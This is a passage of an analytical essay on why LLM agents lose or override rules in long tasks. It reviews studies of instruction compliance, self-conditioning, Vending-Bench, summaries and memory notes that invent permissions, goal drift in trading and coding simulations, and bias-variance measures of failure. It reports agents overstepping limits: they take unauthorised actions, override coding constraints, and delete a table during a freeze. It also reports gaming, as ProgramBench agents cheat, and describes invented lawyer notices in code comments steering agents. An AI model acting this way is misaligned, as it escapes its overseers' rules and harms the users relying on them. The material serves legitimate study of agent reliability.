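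o4-mini also had trouble following several rules at once. When the task involved no arithmetic, it obeyed a single rule in all 20 answers but obeyed five rules together in only 55 per cent of them. If it followed each rule 95 per cent of the time regardless of the others, it would obey all five in about 77 per cent of answers (0.95⁵). The rules therefore seem to have interfered with one another, although 20 answers are too few to be sure. Llama obeyed all five rules in 95 per cent of its answers. Duncan's finding is stranger, because his volunteers did worse even when the additional rules did not apply.

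### What the rule-by-rule results show

Gamage ran 4,416 trials but recorded rule-by-rule results for only four of the 12 models. One of the four, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule. The table shows how often the other three obeyed each rule when Gamage asked for the incident report at turn 5 and at turn 25, in the trials without extra tool descriptions.

| Compliance (%), turn 5 → turn 25 | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
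|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirements** | | | |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with an "AUDIT-OK" tag | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 |
| **Prohibitions** | | | |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 |
| No headings marked with # | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
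| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 |
| Never write "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

Most of the decline is in one rule, the ban on bullet points. Mistral also used more code blocks over time, but all three models continued to follow the other prohibitions well. Qwen usually left out the required tag at the end, even at turn 5. By turn 25, its average compliance was 79 per cent for prohibitions and 78 per cent for requirements. Only Mistral's results fit the claim that compliance with prohibitions declines while compliance with requirements stays steady.

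The claim looks even weaker across all six depths, with and without the extra tool descriptions. On average, Nemotron broke each requirement in 17 per cent of trials and each prohibition in 11 per cent. Qwen's rates were 23 and 17 per cent. Gamage nevertheless reports a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction for both models. That would make sense if the test counted a trial as a failure whenever the model broke any of the five prohibitions, since five prohibitions give more chances to fail than three requirements.

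Compared rule by rule, the two studies agree on a good deal. In both, models rarely used a forbidden word, and some models had trouble with rules about how to end an answer, including Qwen and Nemotron in Gamage's study and DeepSeek in Mittal's. The studies differ mainly on bullet points, but Mittal did not test a ban on them.

### Habits, opportunities and examples

Gamage argues that prohibitions are harder to follow because a model has to override its normal behaviour at every step, while Mittal argues that they are easier because every step is an opportunity to apply them. Both start from the fact that a prohibition applies throughout the answer, so that fact alone isn't enough to predict which rules a model will break.

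How strongly the model tends towards the forbidden behaviour may matter more. Few answers need the word "however", but bullet points, which Gamage banned, are normal in an incident report. The incident number, which Gamage required, is also normal there. Gamage classed both rules as "hard" to show that difficulty did not explain the results. But even at turn 5, Mistral sometimes used bullet points and never left out the number, so the two rules were not equally hard for it.

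A long answer also gives a model more chances to break a ban. Suppose that it breaks a ban with probability q at each of m places where it could do so, independently each time. It then obeys the ban throughout the answer with probability

(1 − q)^m.

If q is 0.01, the model obeys the ban in 82 per cent of answers with 20 such places, but in only 37 per cent of answers with 100. Real bullet points come in lists, so the places are not independent, but compliance still falls as their number grows. If later reports were longer, compliance with the ban could therefore fall even if the rule influenced the model as much as before. A tag at the end needs only one correct action, however long the answer is. Gamage acknowledges that the study did not adjust for length.

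The model's own earlier answers may matter as well. Every reply with an incident number or a bullet point gives the model an example to copy, but obeying a ban leaves no visible example. Gamage accepts that this could help requirements survive, but argues that if it were the full explanation, compliance with requirements would be high from turn 5. That doesn't follow, because examples take time to accumulate. Nemotron included the incident number in 37 per cent of reports at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25, which is the pattern that copying would produce.

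Human evidence gives no simple ranking of prohibitions and requirements either. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* (2021) describes a proposal that people who are bad at suppressing habits are often bad at keeping a goal active. When the goal is inactive or too weak, the automatic response takes over. This would fit the ban on bullet points, where the rule competes with a familiar way of writing. But requirements can also involve fighting a habit. Norman had to buy fish, and he failed because he took his usual route home out of habit.

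Obeying a prohibition can also depend on noticing the right moment, as carrying out a postponed action does. Brandimonte, Ferrante and colleagues (2001), in *Dissociating prospective memory from vigilance processes*, asked people to stop what they were doing whenever either of two targets appeared, so they had to recognise a target before withholding a response. *Differential contributions of working memory and inhibitory control to prospective memory* (2026) distinguishes this recognition from retrieving the intended action and carrying it out while other work competes for attention. An agent told not to change a live database needs the same kind of recognition, because most of its commands are harmless and it has to notice any that would change the database.

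### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether prohibitions fail sooner, researchers would have to state the same rule as a prohibition and as a positive instruction. "Never change the database without permission" and "Ask for permission before every change to the database" call for the same behaviour, so if models followed one less often, the wording would have to be the cause. Gamage's file did not separate the two forms, because it contained both an instruction to use only numbered lists and a prohibition on bullet points.

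The experiment would also need to vary, separately from the wording:

- how often the model does the forbidden thing, or omits the required one, when it has no rule at all;
- whether the rule applies throughout the answer, at the end, or only when a particular event occurs;
- how many turns and tokens separate the rule from that moment;
- whether the model's earlier replies contain examples of obeying or breaking the rule, which researchers could control by editing the history.

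Such a test would need dozens of rules of each kind, since three requirements and five prohibitions are too few to represent all the others, and answers with a similar number of chances to fail. Each rule should state plainly whether it covers the whole job, to avoid the confusion over the rap. Just before the critical moment, the researchers could copy the run and ask one copy which rules apply now, without naming any, while the other carries on. Repeating this many times would show how often models break a rule they can state without a hint, and the question would not affect the behaviour being tested.

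## How do agents lose their place in a task or misremember what was agreed?

An agent can follow every rule and still lose track of the job. It may repeat a finished step, carry a wrong total forward, or try to unpack a delivery that has not arrived. It may also act on a permission that nobody gave because its summary or stored notes wrongly record one. In several experiments, these failures start when a model treats its own earlier text as a reliable record.

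### Following a plan without losing count

A long job can go wrong because the model planned badly or lacked knowledge. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ruled out both causes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by supplying the plan and the knowledge. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

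Even a simple job like this gets riskier with length. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error spoils the job. It then completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives the length that it completes half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second could do jobs ten times as long.

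Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, got almost every first turn right, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. By the formula, its accuracy averaged at most about 95.5 per cent per turn. The first turn is easier than the rest because the total starts at zero and there is nothing to add, but accuracy on individual turns also kept falling as the task went on.

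### Errors that lead to more errors

That decline could come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with sets containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. The more errors the researchers added, the further accuracy fell. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were correct, but they also became less accurate when those answers contained errors.

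Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong answers is quite likely to continue with another. They contrast this with people, who usually improve with practice.

Self-conditioning means that one error makes later errors more likely. In an invented example, a model gets 99 per cent of steps right until its first error and 90 per cent after that. Half of its runs reach step 69 without an error, because self-conditioning begins only after an error. But a run that already contains an error will average about ten more over the next 100 steps, while the simple model, which treats errors as independent, predicts one. Average accuracy at step 69, across runs with and without earlier errors, is about 94.5 per cent. Putting that average into the formula would give a length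 of 12 steps instead of 69.

Models that reason before answering may avoid self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing older turns from the context also helped a model without reasoning, but this works only because the task requires nothing except the latest total. Asking models to check their earlier work had mixed results, partly because the checking used up the context window.

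Reasoning models could also do far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made roughly one error every 10,000 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4 one every 2,000.

These are models from 2025, and newer ones can do longer jobs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds half the time on 60-minute tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 320-minute tasks, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. These results do not show whether the newer models lose count less often or are better at the work.

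It is also uncertain how often self-conditioning affects working agents. Sinha and colleagues read a public collection of failed agent runs whose labels include misjudged progress and plans that had grown too long because of earlier errors. They estimated that about 48 per cent of the failures in ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, resembled self-conditioning, compared with 33 per cent in a simulated online shop and 20 per cent in GAIA, which tests general assistants. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent can also repeat a search because it can't generate a better one. To show that the earlier searches caused the later ones, the researchers would have had to change the agent's history, which they did only in the adding task.

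### Orders that had not arrived

Outside arithmetic tests, an agent also has to keep track of events it does not control. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. The agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email and sent a sub-agent to fill the machine. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the model's context held only the latest 30,000 at any time. The agent had tools to save and look up notes.

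The breakdowns usually began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. Sometimes they arrived later in the day, so the sub-agent reported that it had nothing to stock, and the agent looked for someone to blame instead of waiting. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and wrote to the FBI about the charge.

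The agent had the delivery date, so this is closer to what Reason calls a mistake than to a lapse. In the same run, the agent also got a rule of the simulation wrong. It believed it would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten consecutive days without paying the fee.

In one o3-mini run, the agent began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences, such as saying it would advance to the next day, without making them. It did this for about 1,300 messages. This looks like self-conditioning, since its recent history was full of examples of the wrong format, but nobody tested that by editing the history.

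Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. The one person who tried the job made $844 in five hours, but a single attempt cannot show how much people's results would vary.

Backlund and Petersson conclude that the breakdowns do not come from a full context window. For nine models, they compared the average day on which the window filled with the average day on which sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. The correlation between the two averages was only 0.167.

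That low figure depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, long before its window filled on day 111. Its average and worst scores are also identical, which would be odd for five separate runs. The correlation across the other eight models is 0.81. But even a high correlation does not prove that full windows cause breakdowns, because a model that does little each day takes more simulated days both to fill its window and to reach the point where it goes wrong.

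The timing of individual models' collapses is better evidence. Once the context window is full, its contents stop growing, so further growth cannot explain a collapse 51 days later. But each new message then pushes out the oldest one, so an agent could lose an order or a supplier's terms. The agent's notes should have preserved this information, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never looked them up. In a separate test with only five runs per window size, GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows than with smaller ones.

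According to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer version, Vending-Bench 2, extends the job to a simulated year, and its Arena has several agents compete with one machine each. *AutoVend* also notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A higher bank balance would not show whether an agent had stopped misjudging deliveries.

### Instructions given in pieces

Models can also lose their place in conversations much too short to fill a context window. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages explain that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes.

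When instructions were split into pieces and given over several turns, 15 models did 39 per cent worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the pieces over several turns rather than from rewording them.

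The models' reliability fell more than their ability. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores with the 10th. The 90th percentile fell by 16 per cent, while the gap between the two more than doubled. Given the same information, the same model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail completely in the next.

The models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those answers. Laban and Hayashi suggest that long replies make it harder for a model to distinguish the user's requirements from its own earlier assumptions. One of their tests supports this. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when the user restated every piece of information in a final message, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list with no earlier conversation. The model had all the information in one message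 both times, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation.

The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others, although reasoning had protected Qwen3 in the adding task. Earlier answers may be easier to ignore in that task because a model can work out the total again from the original words, whereas it can mistake an assumption in an earlier draft for part of the request. All of these models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

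### Losing track of who said what

Psychologists call the process of working out where a memory came from source monitoring. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that people infer a memory's source from qualities such as how much it contains of sights, sounds and surroundings, because memories don't come with labels that name their source. People sometimes infer the wrong source. Someone may remember that a meeting has moved but not whether the manager announced it or a colleague guessed. People also confuse things they did with things they only thought about doing, such as locking the front door.

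The harness labels each piece of text in a model's context with its source. A summary or a note in a memory store blends these pieces into a single text, and the labels are lost unless whoever writes it records who said what.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) examined how compaction affects permissions by counting the rules that summaries add. Earlier studies had counted the rules that summaries lose. Agents worked on invented office tasks, such as publishing a report or updating customer records. A ledger outside the model recorded which actions the agent could take and which needed approval, so Chu could check every statement in a summary against it. After compaction, the same model continued with only the system message and the summary.

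The table shows how often two AI readers agreed that a summary contained a restriction or permission with no basis in the ledger or the task.

| Model | Summaries | False restriction | False permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,126 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,076 | 1.7% | 0.9% |

The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the AI readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged. Two people who checked a sample also found more false statements than the AI readers did. The problem is not limited to small models. Chu cites an OpenAI report of a model in training that followed restrictions its predecessor had invented in a summary.

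Many of the false permissions are mistakes about who gave permission. Chu traced 42 of them, and 21 followed a remark, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval", by someone with no power to approve anything. Another 18 followed a real approval that the approver had later withdrawn. In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder at step 1 and withdrew his approval at step 3, but the summary still recorded that he had approved it.

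To test whether such sentences changed the agent's actions, Chu reran the task from the moment of compaction with the false sentence replaced by harmless filler. Over two sets of tasks, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Replacing other sentences made no difference (25 runs), and agents that kept the full history took no unauthorised actions. However, Chu decided to combine the two sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. The summary may also have influenced the agents more than it would in a real product, because they never saw the original request again.

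An agent that acts because it wrongly believes it has permission is making a mistake in Reason's sense, since its plan rests on a false belief. The closest thing to a lapse happened earlier, when the summary left out Mehta's withdrawal.

False restrictions had a less certain effect. In Chu's pre-planned test, agents asked for approval in 126 of 148 runs with the false restriction and in 119 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of these restrictions began when the agent asked to publish to the wrong place and the system refused. The summary then recorded this refusal as a general need for approval. Deleting the false restriction still left the agent without the right place to publish. When Chu wrote the correct permission into the summary, requests for approval dropped to 43 runs.

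Other restrictions began as guesses. In the tasks Chu used to develop the study, the agent's reasoning had already connected approval with the restricted action in 46 of 64 cases, often tentatively, as in "Before publishing, I might need approval". The guess then appeared in the summary as a requirement. People make a very similar error when they remember something they only thought as something that happened.

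The system message had encouraged such guesses with the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu rewrote it to specify that only actions named in the rules or the request need approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent, and agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

### Notes that outlive their source

Some agents save notes for later jobs, and an error in a note can last much longer than an error in a summary. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a failure called authority collapse, in which a note keeps a claim but drops the limits on how the agent may use it. They report finding it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

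The figure comes from *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote pairs of histories in which the same claim came from different sources. In one example, the user says he lives in Seattle in one history, and somebody else says it in the other. An agent could save "The user lives in Seattle" in both cases, but only the user's own statement would justify changing his profile. The researchers gave 350 pairs to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and tested each model with seven sets of instructions for writing notes, most of them adapted from existing memory software.

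The 48 combinations are those in which authority collapse happened at least once in 350 attempts. A combination that made the error only 1 per cent of the time would still have a 97 per cent chance of being included. On average, the error occurred in 17.8 per cent of the cases where the source did not justify the later use, with rates ranging from 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 30.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

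The average also does not show that the models avoided the error mostly by not saving the claim. They left it out of their notes in 74 per cent of cases and saved it with its limits intact in only 8.2 per cent. About two thirds of the claims they saved had lost their limits. The one combination with no errors had saved none of the 350 claims. When Zhan and colleagues instructed models to keep the claim, the error rate rose from 21.6 to 55.8 per cent. It fell to 9.9 per cent when they also asked for the source.

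The researchers then gave agents a note without its source, and a task that depended on the note. The agents took the action in 50.3 per cent of cases where the original source did not allow it and 49.4 per cent of cases where it did. With only the note, they had no way to tell the two kinds of case apart.

Shah and Kathrotia also describe a case in which steps removed from an agent's context still affect its decisions. To save time, the server that runs a model can keep intermediate results from text it has already processed. In a study they cite, the harness deleted an agent's abandoned steps from the history, but the server kept the intermediate results from those steps, which changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases. Searching the text sent to the model would not have revealed the cause, because the steps were no longer in it.

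### Remembering as rebuilding

*Remembering* (1932), by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, is the classic account of how people distort what they remember. Bartlett had people in England read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it later. Their versions became shorter and more conventional, and unfamiliar details disappeared or turned into familiar ones. Canoes, for example, might become boats. He concluded that people rebuild a memory from what remains of it and from their general expectations.

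Chu's false restrictions may have a similar origin. Many companies require approval before publishing, and a model trained on human writing could easily add that requirement when the record does not mention it. Another of Bartlett's methods, in which each person retold the previous person's written version, is closer to repeated compaction.

A person rebuilds a memory each time they need it, and the result can change, whereas an agent that has written a false permission into its notes reads the same words every time until something edits them. Bartlett could check his readers' recollections only because he had the original story. Similarly, an agent's error is easier to correct if the harness has kept the original conversation, because a program or a person can compare the notes with it.

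The source-monitoring account also fits only part of what Zhan and colleagues found. When they repeated their test with notes that stated where the claim had come from, the agents still took the forbidden action in 40.5 per cent of cases.

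## Was the rule forgotten or overridden, and how can one tell?

A log of commands can show that an agent broke a rule, but not whether it had lost the rule, misread it or knowingly overridden it. To find out, an investigator needs the exact text that the harness sent to the model and a way to rerun the step. Few public incidents provide either. Experiments provide both, and in some of them agents broke rules that were in their context and explained in writing what they were doing.

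Incident databases are little help in telling forgotten rules from overridden ones. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure, according to what broke down between the agent and the people involved. One kind, "boundary violation", covers agents that went further than their users thought they had allowed. An agent could do that through what Reason calls a lapse, a mistake or a violation. The researchers also note that such databases record the interaction unevenly, so sorting the cases by cause would often be guesswork.

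### Five tests on one deletion

Suppose an agent is repairing a sales report during a code freeze. In the first message, the user told it to change nothing on the live system until Monday. Three hours later the report fails because the disk is full, and the agent deletes an old, unused table to make room. The harness saved every request, so an investigator can restart the agent on a copy of the database from just before the deletion, as many times as necessary.

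The table shows what each explanation would lead the investigator to expect.

| Test | Rule missing from context | Rule present but unused | Scope misread | Rule overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the freeze in the text the model received? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can a copy of the agent state it when asked? | No | Usually | Yes, perhaps too narrowly | Yes |
| Does repeating it prevent the deletion? | Usually | Usually | Seldom | Sometimes |
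| Does the written reasoning mention it? | No | No | Often | Often |
| Does it count for less when breaking it gains more? | It never counts | Little change | Perhaps | Yes |

The easiest test is to search the text the model received for the rule. A clear absence is the most informative result, because a model that never received the rule could not have decided to ignore it. But the investigator should also look for traces of the rule, such as a warning in a summary to be careful with the live system, since the model could have inferred from them that some limit applied. If the rule is present, the other three explanations remain open.

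To find out whether the model can state the rule, the investigator asks a copy of the agent what restrictions apply to its next step, without mentioning the freeze. If the copy doesn't mention it either, the model probably isn't using that part of its context. A correct answer proves less because, as the cello experiment showed, a model can state something when asked and still fail to act on it.

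*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a third test, which is to restore the relevant information just before the agent decides. If the agent then behaves correctly, the post concludes that the failure came from lost context and that the model's values are sound. If not, the investigator gives the agent a way to ask for more information, in case it never had what it needed. The post attributes any remaining failures to the model's values. It reports no results, and the test doesn't sufficiently support either conclusion.

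A reminder can also stop someone who knew the rule and was about to break it, as when a driver slows down because a passenger reads out the speed limit. A repeated instruction is more recent than the original and may seem more important to a model. A reminder can also fail for reasons unrelated to values. In the re-created inbox case, repeating the rule did not always stop the deletions, and at least one summary had restated the task itself as deleting mail. Varying the reminder gives better evidence. If repeating the freeze instruction word for word does nothing, but adding "this includes unused tables" prevents the deletion, the model had probably misunderstood what the freeze covered.

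When an agent's written reasoning mentions the rule, it can show whether the agent forgot the rule or overrode it. "The freeze covers code, and this is only data" suggests a mistake, while "the freeze applies, but the report is due tonight" is about the strongest evidence of a violation that a text can give. If the reasoning doesn't mention the rule, that is only weak evidence that the agent forgot it, because a model's written reasoning can omit things that affected its output.

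The last test is easy to get wrong. An agent that has lost the rule will also delete tables more often when it has more to gain, because nothing but usefulness then guides it. So the investigator needs to know how often the agent deletes the table when nobody has mentioned a freeze. If the model misses the rule with probability m, whatever the stakes, and always obeys it otherwise, then

rate with the rule = m × rate without the rule.

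Without the rule, an agent might delete the table in 10 per cent of runs when the disk is half full and in 80 per cent when the report cannot finish otherwise. If m is 0.2, the rates with the rule are 2 and 16 per cent. Deletions rise eightfold, but the rule prevents the same share of them in both situations. If the rates with the rule were instead 0 and 60 per cent, the rule would be much less effective when it blocked the task, which would suggest that the model was weighing the rule against the task. An urgent error message could also have drawn the model's attention away from the rule, so this interpretation would need support from the model's reasoning.

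### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Some of the best-controlled evidence comes from research on goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a portfolio for a fictional firm. The system message instructed the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks made it impossible to do both. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received emails and news stories that encouraged it to pursue the other goal but never instructed it to switch.

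The drift score is the share of the budget an undisturbed agent puts into the right stocks, minus the share the pressured agent puts into them. If the shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if told to minimise emissions. The goal was in the system message throughout, so lost text cannot explain the drift.

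The scores fell sharply when the system message added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should completely ignore emissions. The models may have needed a stronger reminder, but the addition also changed what the instruction meant. A fund manager told to maximise profits might reasonably listen to a shareholder who worries about emissions, but this would be harder to justify if the manager had also been told to ignore emissions. Some of the drift may therefore have been a mistake about the instruction's scope. While designing the experiment, Arike and colleagues also noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. If a model had simply lost track of its goal, we would expect the kind of argument to matter less.

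In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then switch back. Agents drifted more when the first phase was longer. To test whether distance from the instruction caused this, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one token repeated to the same length. Almost every model drifted much less. When the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of strings.

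They conclude that agents drift mostly by continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, this drift is more like the bus driver following his usual route than like forgetting an instruction or deciding to disobey it.

The combined test added outside pressure to the switch of goals, and at the end of each run the researchers asked the model what its goal was. GPT-4o mini named a wrong goal in a large majority of its runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The wrong answers suggest that GPT-4o mini had lost its goal, but the question came after the trades, so the model could have inferred its answer from them. Asking a copy of the agent before it drifted would have been more informative.

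Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stayed at or near zero drift for all 30 steps. But several drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal after taking over. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually appeared to identify the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

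When the takeover followed a long phase with the opposite goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. An agent that had decided against its goal would be unlikely to keep buying stocks that served that goal. A missed step is more likely, although unclear wording also contributed in other tests. GPT-5-mini struggled to meet its goal fully until the system message specified that the budget included stocks it already held.

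Menon and colleagues also rewrote the system message halfway through a run, changing the goal from profit to lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept making money. The researchers could not tell whether these models had missed the change or had chosen to continue as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better with reasoning on. That result fits a missed change somewhat better, but reasoning could also have affected how the model resolved a conflict it had already noticed.

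### Coding agents that had reasons to disobey

In the clearest examples of overriding, the agent had an instruction that went against its training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models 12 consecutive programming requests, with a constraint in a file that OpenCode copies into the system message. In one version, the agent had to send user records through a data system without anonymising them, which the file described as legally authorised. In the opposite version, it had to anonymise them. Some runs also included code comments arguing against whichever constraint applied.

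Without comments in favour of privacy, GPT-5 mini followed the order to send identifiable records, but with them it broke the order almost every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted strongly towards privacy. Neither model drifted much when the constraint protected privacy and the comments argued for more useful data.

This asymmetry alone would not prove that the models overrode the rule. A model that had lost the rule would return to its usual practice, which for these two models is probably to protect personal data. The runs without comments are stronger evidence, because they show that GPT-5 mini could find and apply the rule. The comments did not hide the rule and, if anything, drew attention to it by discussing the exact setting it covered.

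The researchers also used another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to look for violations that the agent had explicitly planned. In a test that set efficiency against security, GPT-5 mini had to skip a repeated security check to save time. When comments favoured security, planned violations rose from none at the first request to 100 per cent by the ninth. Forgetting is a very poor explanation for these planned violations.

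One constraint required agents to write certain passwords directly into the code, a convenient but insecure practice. Even without comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly left them out. Gemini, used in the same way as before, found no planned violations among these failures, and Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents had simply failed to follow the instruction. The scoring program counted a violation whenever none of the passwords appeared, so it could not distinguish an agent that had overlooked them from one that had refused to use them. Gemini's readings were also somewhat inconsistent, and it would have missed silent refusals.

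Calling the planned cases violations may be unfair to the agents. The most severe comments contained supposed orders from the company's lawyers, "effective immediately", banning what the system message required. An employee who found such a notice might follow it in good faith, believing that it replaced the older rule. That would be a mistake if the notice were false, but perhaps not if it were true. Either way, anyone able to edit the code could steer the agent with an invented warning, which is the danger Saebo and colleagues point out.

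By contrast, when comments argued for more useful data, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes ignored a privacy rule and openly told the user that it was exporting records "without anonymization". It knew what it was doing, at least in the sense that it described the action correctly.

### Cheating before anything was lost

In the ProgramBench runs, agents began cheating before the harness first shortened, or compacted, their history, so Salle and colleagues conclude that lost rules cannot explain when an agent starts to cheat.

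The violation may also be the reason the rule is missing from the summary, since an agent that is already doing something forbidden may have little incentive to restate the ban. In that case, an investigator who checked only the final context would wrongly call the failure a lapse. The remedy is to search every saved request, beginning with the first forbidden step.

Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom reached compaction in these experiments, yet it broke the rules in most of its ProgramBench runs. This gives some support to the view that a model can cheat without losing context. But a model can also fail to use text that is still in its context, and a context that grows to 160,000 tokens or more before the first compaction is long enough for that to happen. The timing rules out deletion by a summary as the cause, but it doesn't rule out inattention. Salle and colleagues did not rerun the decisions with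 the rule restated, which would have helped to separate inattention from a choice to cheat.

### Does the error go the same way each time?

A different approach ignores the cause of a single failure and asks whether the model fails consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same question at least 30 times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

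Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They see high bias as a sign that a model consistently pursues the wrong outcome, and they compare failures from high variance to industrial accidents.

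The deletion during the freeze shows how the split works. Score a run 1 if the agent deletes the table and 0 if it does not, so that the right answer is 0. If the agent deletes the table in a share q of runs, its average squared error is q. The bias is q, so bias² is q², and the variance is q(1 − q). The share of the error that comes from variance is therefore

q(1 − q) / q = 1 − q.

An agent whose summary has lost the freeze might delete the table in 95 per cent of runs. Its error-incoherence would be only 0.05, so the failure would look highly systematic even though the agent did not know about the freeze. An agent that knows about the freeze and overrides it in 10 per cent of runs would have an error-incoherence of 0.9. In this case the measure depends only on how often the agent fails, so it does not distinguish a lapse from a violation.

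Hägele and colleagues tested whether longer tasks make failures more erratic, giving Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up more of their error. Because hard questions also take longer, the researchers compared the shorter and longer halves of the answers to each question. The longer answers were less consistent but about as accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made most of them slightly more consistent, so erratic errors were associated with unusually long reasoning on a given question rather than with a larger budget.

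Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. The researchers note that this is often impractical for agents, because real actions are hard to undo. For example, if an agent deletes a table in one of ten runs, averaging the runs won't restore it.

### Objections to the "hot mess"

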